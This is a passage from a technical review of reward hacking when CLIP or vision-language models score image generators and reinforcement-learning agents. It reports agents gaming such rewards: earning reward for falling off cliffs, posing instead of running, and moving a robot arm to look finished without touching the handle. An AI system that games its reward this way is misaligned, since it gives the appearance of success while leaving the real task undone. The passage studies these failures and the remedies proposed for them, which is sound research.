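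*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces an image's reward with the lowest reward found after small changes to the image:

$$r_{\text{flat}}(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta)$$

The limit ρ caps the size of the changes δ. Under this rule, a fine pattern that fools the reward model only in one exact form no longer earns a high reward. The paper reports that ordinary training on HPSv2.1 lowered other scores and visual quality, while a version of this method that also varied the reward model's weights improved all the scores.

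Wang and colleagues instead replaced scores with comparisons. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training on this reward raised the generator's result on their benchmark from 61.3 to 69.5 per cent, compared with 63.6 per cent for training on UnifiedReward scores. The images also kept their normal colours.

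They converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates to separate the effect of comparisons from that of a better judge. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, but the benchmark score was only 64.3 per cent, so most of the benchmark gain seems to come from the better judge.

Their theory doesn't fully explain why the conversion helped. If eight images all have different scores, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however close the scores are. GRPO then normalises these win rates, so a trivial difference can still count as much as a large one. Win rates may help by limiting the influence of outliers. The highest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65 with ordinary scores but 1.53 with win rates.

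Comparisons take more computation, but the increase was moderate. For groups of eight, the time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

### Combining several rewards

A second reward can help if it penalises what the first one encourages. When Wang and colleagues added the plain CLIP score to HPSv2, the benchmark result rose from 58.8 to 61.8 per cent, just above the original model's 61.3. Over-saturation decreased but didn't disappear. Adding the CLIP score to their comparison method raised the result from 69.5 to 70.0 per cent and slightly reduced image quality, with no obvious reward hacking.

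Ba and colleagues argue that combined rewards still fail because training uses one global target, although some prompts allow higher scores than others. They write the loss as a constant $C$ minus the weighted rewards, but the constant can't be the cause because it has no effect on the gradient. A more convincing version of their argument is that nothing stops training from pushing the score higher on a prompt whose images already score about as high as good images can.

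Their method sets a separate target for each prompt:

1. Generate 50 images for the prompt and score them with all four rewards.
2. Keep the images that no other image matches or beats on every score while beating them on at least one. These form the Pareto frontier.
3. Train the generator to move its weaker images towards the scores on that frontier.
4. Every 100 steps, have GPT-4o inspect the images. If they show signs of breakdown, remove the reward that seems responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint.
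5. Once the remaining rewards seem stable, update the targets with new images during training.

In one reported run, GPT-4o removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving only the ICT and HP rewards. In a human evaluation with 300 prompts, people preferred the final model's images to the original model's 76 per cent of the time, and to those of a model trained only on HP 61 per cent of the time. A good part of the improvement may therefore come from HP.

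It is also unclear whether GPT-4o attributed the hacking to the right reward. For one prompt, human experts attributed a breakdown from step 200 onwards to HPS. But between steps 100 and 500, the HPS score fell from 0.256 to 0.224, while ICT rose from 0.78 to 0.87 and HP rose slightly. If reward hacking means that the exploited score goes up, these changes are at least as consistent with hacking of ICT and HP.

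### Penalising visible artefacts

Hong and colleagues added a reward, ArtifactReward, that directly targets distorted objects. It is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The researchers used about 200 labelled images to find a better wording for the question, without retraining the model. The resulting detector scored the cleaner image higher in 80 per cent of their test pairs.

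Adding this detector to HPSv2 made the generator's images more realistic, according to GPT-4o:

| Larger Janus-Pro model | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall WISE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| Trained on HPSv2 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| Trained on HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

The lower aesthetic score is probably acceptable, because some of HPSv2's gain came from exaggerated colours. The detector also improved overall results with the other rewards tested. But the detector still misjudges about one pair in five, and a generator trained on it for long enough could learn to produce the artefacts it misses.

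## Do reinforcement-learning agents exploit a CLIP reward?

Reinforcement-learning agents sometimes exploit a CLIP reward. In a video game that requires many steps, agents trained with a CLIP-based reward earned some of it by falling off cliffs. But a simulated humanoid that received only CLIP scores as its reward learned to kneel and do the splits, and the researchers saw little reward hacking. Agents often fail without exploiting the reward, because the score gives them too little guidance to learn from.

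### From a sentence to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Someone normally has to write a formula for the reward. This is easy for standing up, where the height of the robot's centre of mass will do, but hard for sitting in the lotus position. With CLIP, a sentence replaces the formula:

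1. The agent moves, and the simulator computes the new state.
2. The simulator renders that state as an image $I_t$.
3. CLIP embeds the image. It embeds the instruction $T$ only once, because the text stays the same.
4. The reward is the CLIP score of the image and the instruction, $r_t=s(I_t,T)$.
5. A standard learning algorithm changes the agent to increase the total reward it can expect, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less.

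The agent's learning algorithm uses only the value of the reward, unlike the searches in earlier sections, which followed a gradient through CLIP to the pixels. The agent also collects the reward at every step, so it gains by staying in a high-scoring state.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a method for autonomous driving, still describes this similarity as the technical foundation for using vision-language models as rewards.

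### Eight poses for a simulated humanoid

In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight short instructions, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One of the researchers then watched 100 attempts at each task and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid was in the right pose at least half the time.

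| Task | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

These figures come from the best of four training runs per task, so an average run may have done worse. However, the researchers picked the best run by its CLIP reward, without considering how the humanoid behaved, so they would have selected any run that earned the highest score by exploiting CLIP. For five tasks, the highest-scoring run did what the instruction described.

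The three failures have different likely causes. The humanoid's feet are round, so standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator. A humanoid with its arms crossed or its hands on its hips looks much like one just standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect CLIP can't tell these poses apart well enough.

The success rate for kneeling depended on how the simulator looked. With the standard colours and camera, it was 36 per cent. More realistic colours for the body and background raised it to 91 per cent, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100 per cent. CLIP was trained on web images, so its scores are probably more reliable when the rendered images look more like photographs.

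### Goal-baseline regularisation

Much of an image embedding has nothing to do with the task and may reflect details such as the colour of the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues reduce the influence of such details with a baseline, a second text that describes the scene without the goal. For the kneeling task, the baseline is "a humanoid robot".

Let $g$ be the embedding of the goal text, $b$ that of the baseline text and $z$ that of the image, all of length 1. Let $L$ be the straight line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

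$$R(z)=1-\tfrac12\bigl\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L z+(1-\alpha)z-g\bigr\|^2$$

$\text{proj}_L z$ is the point on the line closest to the image embedding, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the regularisation. The formula gives the ordinary CLIP score at α = 0 and depends only on the image's position along the line at α = 1.

Splitting the distance into two parts makes the effect clearer. Let $a$ be the distance along the line from the projected image to the goal text, and $p$ the distance from the image embedding to the line. These two directions are at right angles, so

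$$R(z)=1-\tfrac12\bigl[a^2+(1-\alpha)^2p^2\bigr]$$

At α = 0.5, the squared distance from the line counts only a quarter as much as in the ordinary score.

This also weakens the trick behind master images. Suppose an image's CLIP scores with the goal and the baseline both rise by $d$. Its position along the line doesn't change, and the reward rises by only $(1-\alpha)^2d$. At α = 0.5, a shared increase of 0.2 adds 0.05 to the reward, and at α = 1 it adds nothing. The formula gives no such protection when only the score with the goal rises.

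On the kneeling task, regularisation brought the reward closer to human judgements for all the CLIP models tested, especially the smaller ones. Most intermediate values of α did better than 0 or 1. But the success rates in the table above come from training without regularisation, so regularisation can't explain why the humanoid learned.

### When the score is too coarse to learn from

A CLIP reward can peak in the right place and still fail to train an agent. Rocamonde and colleagues found this with MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. When the simulator drew the scene in its usual abstract style, the CLIP score was highest near the hilltop but gave poor guidance on the way there, and the agents failed to learn. With realistic textures and regularisation, the score followed the slope of the hill more closely, and the agents reached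 a success rate of 100 per cent at most values of α.

The size of the CLIP model made a similar difference. On the kneeling task, agents trained with the largest of four models, ViT-bigG-14, succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts over two training runs, while those trained with the other three, including the fairly large ViT-H-14, never succeeded.

The underlying scores improved much more gradually. To measure this, the researchers labelled images as kneeling or not kneeling and compared the labels with the CLIP reward. They used a measure called EPIC distance, which for tasks of this kind is

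$$D=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the reward and the labels. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation. It fell steadily as the CLIP models got larger, with no sudden change to match the jump in success from 0 to 100 per cent. A reward can therefore be getting better for some time before any agent can learn from it.

To tell whether an agent with a success rate of zero exploited its reward, researchers also have to look at how much reward it collected. If reward and success both stay low, the reward probably gave the agent too little guidance. If the reward climbs while success stays low, the agent has found another way to earn it. A third possibility is that doing the task properly would earn the agent more, but the learning algorithm hasn't produced that behavior.

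That third problem affected the humanoids, which often fell over after reaching the right pose. The CLIP reward typically dropped when they fell, so they would have received more reward by holding the pose.

### Two studies with little reward hacking

In preliminary experiments, Rocamonde's team saw behaviour that looked like reward hacking with smaller CLIP models, but it disappeared with larger ones. The researchers were somewhat surprised to find so little of it, and they left open whether CLIP rewards are robust under stronger optimisation. They also recommended independent monitoring of such agents, because a short text description may leave out part of what people want.

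Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind found no reward hacking within their training budget (*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, 2023). They used a different reward, which compares the agent's goal with other goals it could have received. The image's CLIP scores with all the goals are turned into probabilities, using the same formula as CLIP's training. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the probability of its current goal is above a threshold β, and 0 otherwise. The episode ends when the agent gets a reward of 1, so it can't collect more by staying where it is.

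An image that scored equally well with all $n$ goals would have a probability of only $1/n$ for each, so it would earn nothing at any threshold above $1/n$, however high its raw CLIP scores. To earn the reward, an image has to be well inside the goal's concept region, described earlier. This reward therefore protects better against master images than the raw score does.

The agents had to find, lift and move objects in a simulated home, or open apps on a simulated Android phone. During training they received only the CLIP-based reward, but the researchers also recorded whether the agents had really achieved their goals. The two measures rose together, and although a gap between them persisted, true success never fell while the CLIP-based reward kept rising.

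Here too, as the CLIP models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they became more accurate on recorded behaviour, and agents trained on their rewards achieved more of their goals.

For the phone tasks, goals worded as descriptions of the result, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", worked better than commands such as "Open [app]". Baumli and colleagues think this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe what an image shows.

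### Rewards for falling off a cliff

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) got much worse results on longer tasks. They used three games: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must fetch a key and escape from a room; Minigrid, a maze-like world of simple shapes; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The agents had a written walkthrough for each game. They received the game's own rare rewards, plus an extra reward when their recent behaviour was similar to the current instruction.

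The similarity scores came from two reward models, Pixl2R and ELLM-, built on CLIP and on X-CLIP, a related model for video. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned these models, so the results are evidence about similarity rewards in general and don't directly test the public CLIP model.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents received rewards across large areas of the game, even for falling off cliffs. They also tended to perform the easiest part of an instruction, such as moving in a certain direction, and skip actions that needed careful timing. These rewards were false positives, because the behaviour didn't fulfil the instruction.

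Huang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in cosine similarity that produce such rewards:

- **Similar words, different results.** "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" have similar embeddings, although they lead to different states.
- **Missing or reordered steps.** The models gave high scores to behaviour that the researchers had cut short or reversed. An agent can therefore earn a reward by doing part of a task, or by doing the right things in the wrong order.

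CLIP has similar trouble with captions that swap who does what to whom. The consequences are more serious in a long task, because an agent that does the steps in the wrong order may have to start again.

The researchers compared these rewards with DEIR, a curiosity reward that encourages agents to explore and uses no instructions. The table gives the agents' scores in each game:

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
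|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity (Pixl2R) | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity (ELLM-) | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and curiosity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and curiosity | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The similarity rewards did worse than curiosity in all three games. They also did worse than no extra reward, although the difference in Montezuma's Revenge was small. Adding curiosity didn't make up for this loss in Minigrid or Crafter.

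False positives probably don't explain all of this, because in Minigrid the reward models also often gave no reward when the agent had reached its goal. Huang and colleagues attribute these misses to the game's abstract shapes, which are unlike the images the models were trained on.

### False rewards and missing rewards

Huang and colleagues tested which kind of error does more harm by replacing the learned reward with an artificial one that they could control. One version left out some of the rewards for correct behaviour. The other gave all of those rewards but added a small false reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering part of the map. Agents did worse with the false rewards than with the missing ones.

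A false reward gives the agent a reason to go to the wrong place and perhaps to stop searching, whereas a missing reward leaves it to search as it would have without help. The researchers also support this with a theoretical argument. They treat the extra reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. If the estimate is never too high, the bias it can add to what the agent learns is limited. Missing rewards keep the estimate low, but false rewards push it too high and remove that limit.

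This conclusion may not apply as strongly to easier tasks. Huang and colleagues chose games with very rare rewards and long sequences of steps, and they acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect of false positives. Rewarding a partly correct attempt can also help an agent explore.

Their remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), makes the reward harder to get. It has two parts:

1. **A high threshold.** The researchers collect examples of behaviour that really fulfils its instruction and measure the similarity scores. They set the threshold $\hat q$ so that a chosen share of these examples would pass. Behaviour above the threshold earns a reward once, and behaviour below it earns nothing.
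2. **A deduction for frequent rewards.** If an instruction seems to be fulfilled most of the time, the signal is probably unreliable, so its reward goes down.

Let $q$ be the similarity between the agent's behaviour and the instruction, and $f$ the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the instruction seemed to be fulfilled. The reward is

$$r=\max\bigl(\mathbf 1[q\ge\hat q]-f,\;0\bigr)$$

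The bracketed term is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the model detects "climb the ladder" in 80 per cent of steps, the agent earns only 0.2 for it.

BiMI raised Pixl2R's score in Minigrid from 12.4 to 37.5, and most of this improvement came from the threshold. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents now earned very little for falling off cliffs, but their score rose only from 0.142 to 0.162. The remaining rewards were too rare to guide them through the game.

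Adding the repaired reward, BiMI, to curiosity clearly helped in only one of the three games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the Pixl2R agent scored 0.267 with both rewards and 0.174 with curiosity alone. The gain in Minigrid was small, from 55.5 to 57.7, and in Crafter the score fell from 19.7 to 11.0.

### Getting the picture right without doing the task

An agent can also earn a high similarity score by producing the visible result of an action without performing it. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simulated robot arm that was supposed to open a door. The arm moved to where its gripper would be after opening the door, but it never touched the handle. When asked to close a window, it moved near the window and again didn't touch the handle.

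Fu and colleagues call such rewards fuzzy because they capture roughly what a task is about but miss important details. Most of their experiments used LIV, a model similar to CLIP but designed for robotics. Agents trained only on the similarity reward had a success rate of zero on each of ten robot-arm tasks, and goal-baseline regularisation didn't help.

These agents had no other reward. The next table shows what happened when the agents also received a reward of 1 for completing the task:

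| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 37% |
| Task reward and LIV similarity | 28% |
| Task reward and CLIP similarity | 38% |
| FuRL with LIV | 76% |
| FuRL with CLIP | 70% |

Adding raw CLIP similarity barely changed the average success rate, and adding LIV similarity lowered it. FuRL roughly doubled the success rate by adding two safeguards.

The first is to correct the reward during training. FuRL leaves CLIP or LIV unchanged but passes its image and text embeddings through two small networks. It trains these networks to give images from successful attempts a higher reward than images from failed ones. For a good image $I^+$ and a worse image $I^-$, the loss is

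$$\max\bigl(0,\;r(I^-)-r(I^+)+\delta\bigr)$$

where δ is the margin by which the good image should lead. Within a successful attempt, later images should also score higher than earlier ones. Before there are any successes, FuRL uses a picture of the finished task and favours images whose embeddings are closer to it.

The second safeguard is for agents that get stuck. Another agent, which learns only from the task reward, takes turns with the first in controlling the arm. If the first agent keeps returning to a misleading position, the other can move the arm away from it. Without the other agent, FuRL failed completely at opening the door and pressing a button.

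FuRL requires a signal that the robot has actually succeeded, so it can't replace the task reward with a sentence. It also failed to insert a peg and to pick up and place an object, as did all the other methods.

### An agent that is told to run

A single image can't show whether a robot is running or just holding a running pose. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MVR*, point out that an agent can maximise image–text similarity by repeatedly taking up the pose that best matches the word "running". Even a perfect CLIP would have this problem, because the pose does match the text well.

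They measured the effect on humanoid tasks with a maximum score of 1,000. The agents received the standard task reward, either alone or with an extra reward based on images or videos:

| Task | Task reward only | With CLIP similarity | With MVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 648 | 15 | 749 |
| Walk | 511 | 535 | 927 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 919 |
| Sit | 822 | 294 | 861 |
| Balance | 257 | 654 | 300 |

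CLIP similarity ruined running but helped with standing and balancing, where, unlike in running, the agent has to hold a pose. It also made sitting much worse, which doesn't fit this pattern. The scores are averages over only three training runs, and some scores varied a lot between runs.

The comparison also puts CLIP at some disadvantage. Luo and colleagues used ViT-H-14, one of the models that had failed as a reward for training the humanoid to kneel. To save time, they also trained a separate model to predict CLIP's scores and used its predictions as the reward.

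Their own method, multi-view video reward shaping (MVR), scores short videos from four camera angles. It uses these scores to learn how relevant each state of the robot is to the instruction. If $h(x)$ is the relevance of state $x$, the agent's total reward is

$$r(x)=r_{\text{task}}(x)+w\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\log\sigma(h(x)-h(x'))\bigr]$$

Here $w$ sets the weight of the extra reward, σ converts any number into a probability, and $x'$ is a state from one of the ten best-scoring sequences so far. The extra reward is always negative and approaches zero as $h(x)$ rises. Once the agent's states are more relevant than those in the best sequences, it gains less and less by raising $h(x)$ further. The task reward then has more influence, which limits how much reward the agent can get by exploiting the video model.

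### CLIP as a supplement

*Reward-Zero*, from March 2026, also uses CLIP only as an addition to an ordinary task reward. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, measure progress by combining two similarities:

$$\Phi(I_t)=0.7\,s(I_t,T)-0.3\cos\bigl(f(I_t),f(I_0)\bigr)$$

The first term is the CLIP score between the current image and a description of the finished task. The second lowers the reward if the current image looks like the starting image $I_0$. This encourages the robot to change something, but a change in the wrong direction also reduces the penalty.

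The researchers tested the measure on six recorded episodes of robots completing a task. Each episode had four images, taken at the start, about one third and two thirds of the way through, and at the end. The measure rose, as it should, in 13 of the 18 steps between images, and the final image always scored higher than the first. But the measure rose at every step in only two episodes.

An alternative method, which used a vision-language model to describe each image in words, got 12 of the 18 steps right. CLIP's result was practically the same, but it took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 2 seconds for the alternative.

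CLIP did best when the scene changed visibly, such as when a drawer opened, and did worse with small objects. In the peg-insertion task, the peg was only about 7 pixels wide in the image CLIP received, so it could fit inside a single patch of the encoder's grid. This left CLIP with little information about how far the peg had gone in.

A four-legged robot walking to a target learned faster and succeeded more often when the researchers added the CLIP-based signal to the task reward. This supports using CLIP for extra guidance, but the task reward was still there to discourage behaviour that only looks right.

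### Why the results differ

Most agents can't produce the images that exploit CLIP best. The humanoid controls its joints, but the simulator sets the colours, textures and camera angle. The humanoid therefore can't produce the fine patterns that a free search over pixels finds, and it can reach a misleading image only if one of its poses creates one.

Larger CLIP models helped here, although a larger model led to noise in Lee and Chang's three-dimensional grids. This may be because their search could create almost any pattern, while an agent mostly produces fairly ordinary pictures of a robot, which a larger model seems to judge more accurately.

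Agents may have more ways to exploit a CLIP reward in a simulator with a screen. The agents in DeepMind's phone experiment could type, and CLIP often mistakes a written word for the thing it names, so an agent asked to open an app might earn the reward by typing the app's name instead. Baumli and colleagues report no such behaviour, but an agent with more training might learn it.

Gradient ascent also moves directly towards a higher score, while an agent has to find high-scoring behaviour by chance and then learn to repeat it. The humanoids that fell over hadn't even found the best reward available for doing their task correctly. Their failure to exploit the reward is therefore weak evidence about a more capable agent, which might find exploits they missed.

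Task length matters because one image can show a pose but not a sequence of actions. An image of the humanoid kneeling is enough to show that it has completed the kneeling task. In Montezuma's Revenge, a reward for one step can lead the agent away from the next, and the reward model can be wrong at many more points. The robot arm's tasks were short, but the final image alone didn't show that the arm had moved the door.

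How the agent receives the reward also affects the result. Baumli and colleagues compared the goal with other goals, gave the reward once, and then ended the episode. Huang and colleagues studied agents that could keep collecting rewards for similar behaviour up to a limit. No study has varied all these factors separately, so their relative importance is unclear.

### What had replaced CLIP rewards by late 2026

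By late 2026, robotics researchers had largely moved on to models that estimate from video how much of a task is complete. In February, *TOPReward* (2026) already described recent work as having converged on estimating progress. It computes its estimate from the probabilities that a vision-language model assigns to possible answers. In October, *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) introduced a benchmark for estimating progress when a robot makes mistakes and recovers from them.

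In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on 45,000 scored episodes of real robots. The models take video of a whole attempt and rate its progress from 1 to 5. Existing robot recordings mostly show successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing successful videos with instructions for different or slightly different tasks, and by cutting videos short to show partly completed tasks. These examples include many of the near misses that CLIP's similarity score handles badly.

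Lee and colleagues also compared kinds of reward in simulation. Agents learned nearly as fast from a learned progress score as from the true reward, but significantly more slowly from a model that only predicted success or failure. The yes-or-no reward in BiMI succeeded under different conditions. It replaced a noisy similarity score that agents could collect repeatedly, while RoboReward gives one rating at the end of an attempt. If that rating is fairly accurate, it can safely give credit for partial success.

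In a test of 22 vision-language models on real robot episodes, none was reliable on every kind of task. The two RoboReward models ranked first and fourth, ahead of many much larger models. When the researchers trained a real robot with rewards from the larger RoboReward model, it succeeded more often than with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, but less often than with rewards from people.

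More accurate reward models also led to better agents in the simulations, with a correlation of 0.83. But the researchers measured accuracy on episodes that didn't come from agents trained against the model, so their measurements can miss errors that an agent will find later.

Newer reward models can still be exploited. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL to assess whether a robot arm had completed its task, and used the output as the reward. When the robot had to fit a nut onto a peg, the reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero in all five runs. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

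Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training starts. A person or a scripted controller first provides a few demonstrations, and the researchers mark the moment of success in each. A second model then looks at the reward model's mistakes and proposes a clearer instruction. The program keeps the new version if it increases

$$\text{TNR}+0.01\,\text{TPR}$$

TNR is the share of moments when the task is unfinished that the reward model correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of successes that it correctly accepts. The small weight on TPR makes avoiding false positives the priority, in line with the findings from Montezuma's Revenge.

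This objective gives 1.00 out of a possible 1.01 to an instruction that makes the model answer "no" every time, although an agent could learn nothing from those answers. Once the search found such an instruction, it rarely found a better one, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result. Agents trained with the rewritten instructions did better than those trained with other vision-language rewards that need few or no examples. The method also worked for a real robot putting a lid on a pot.
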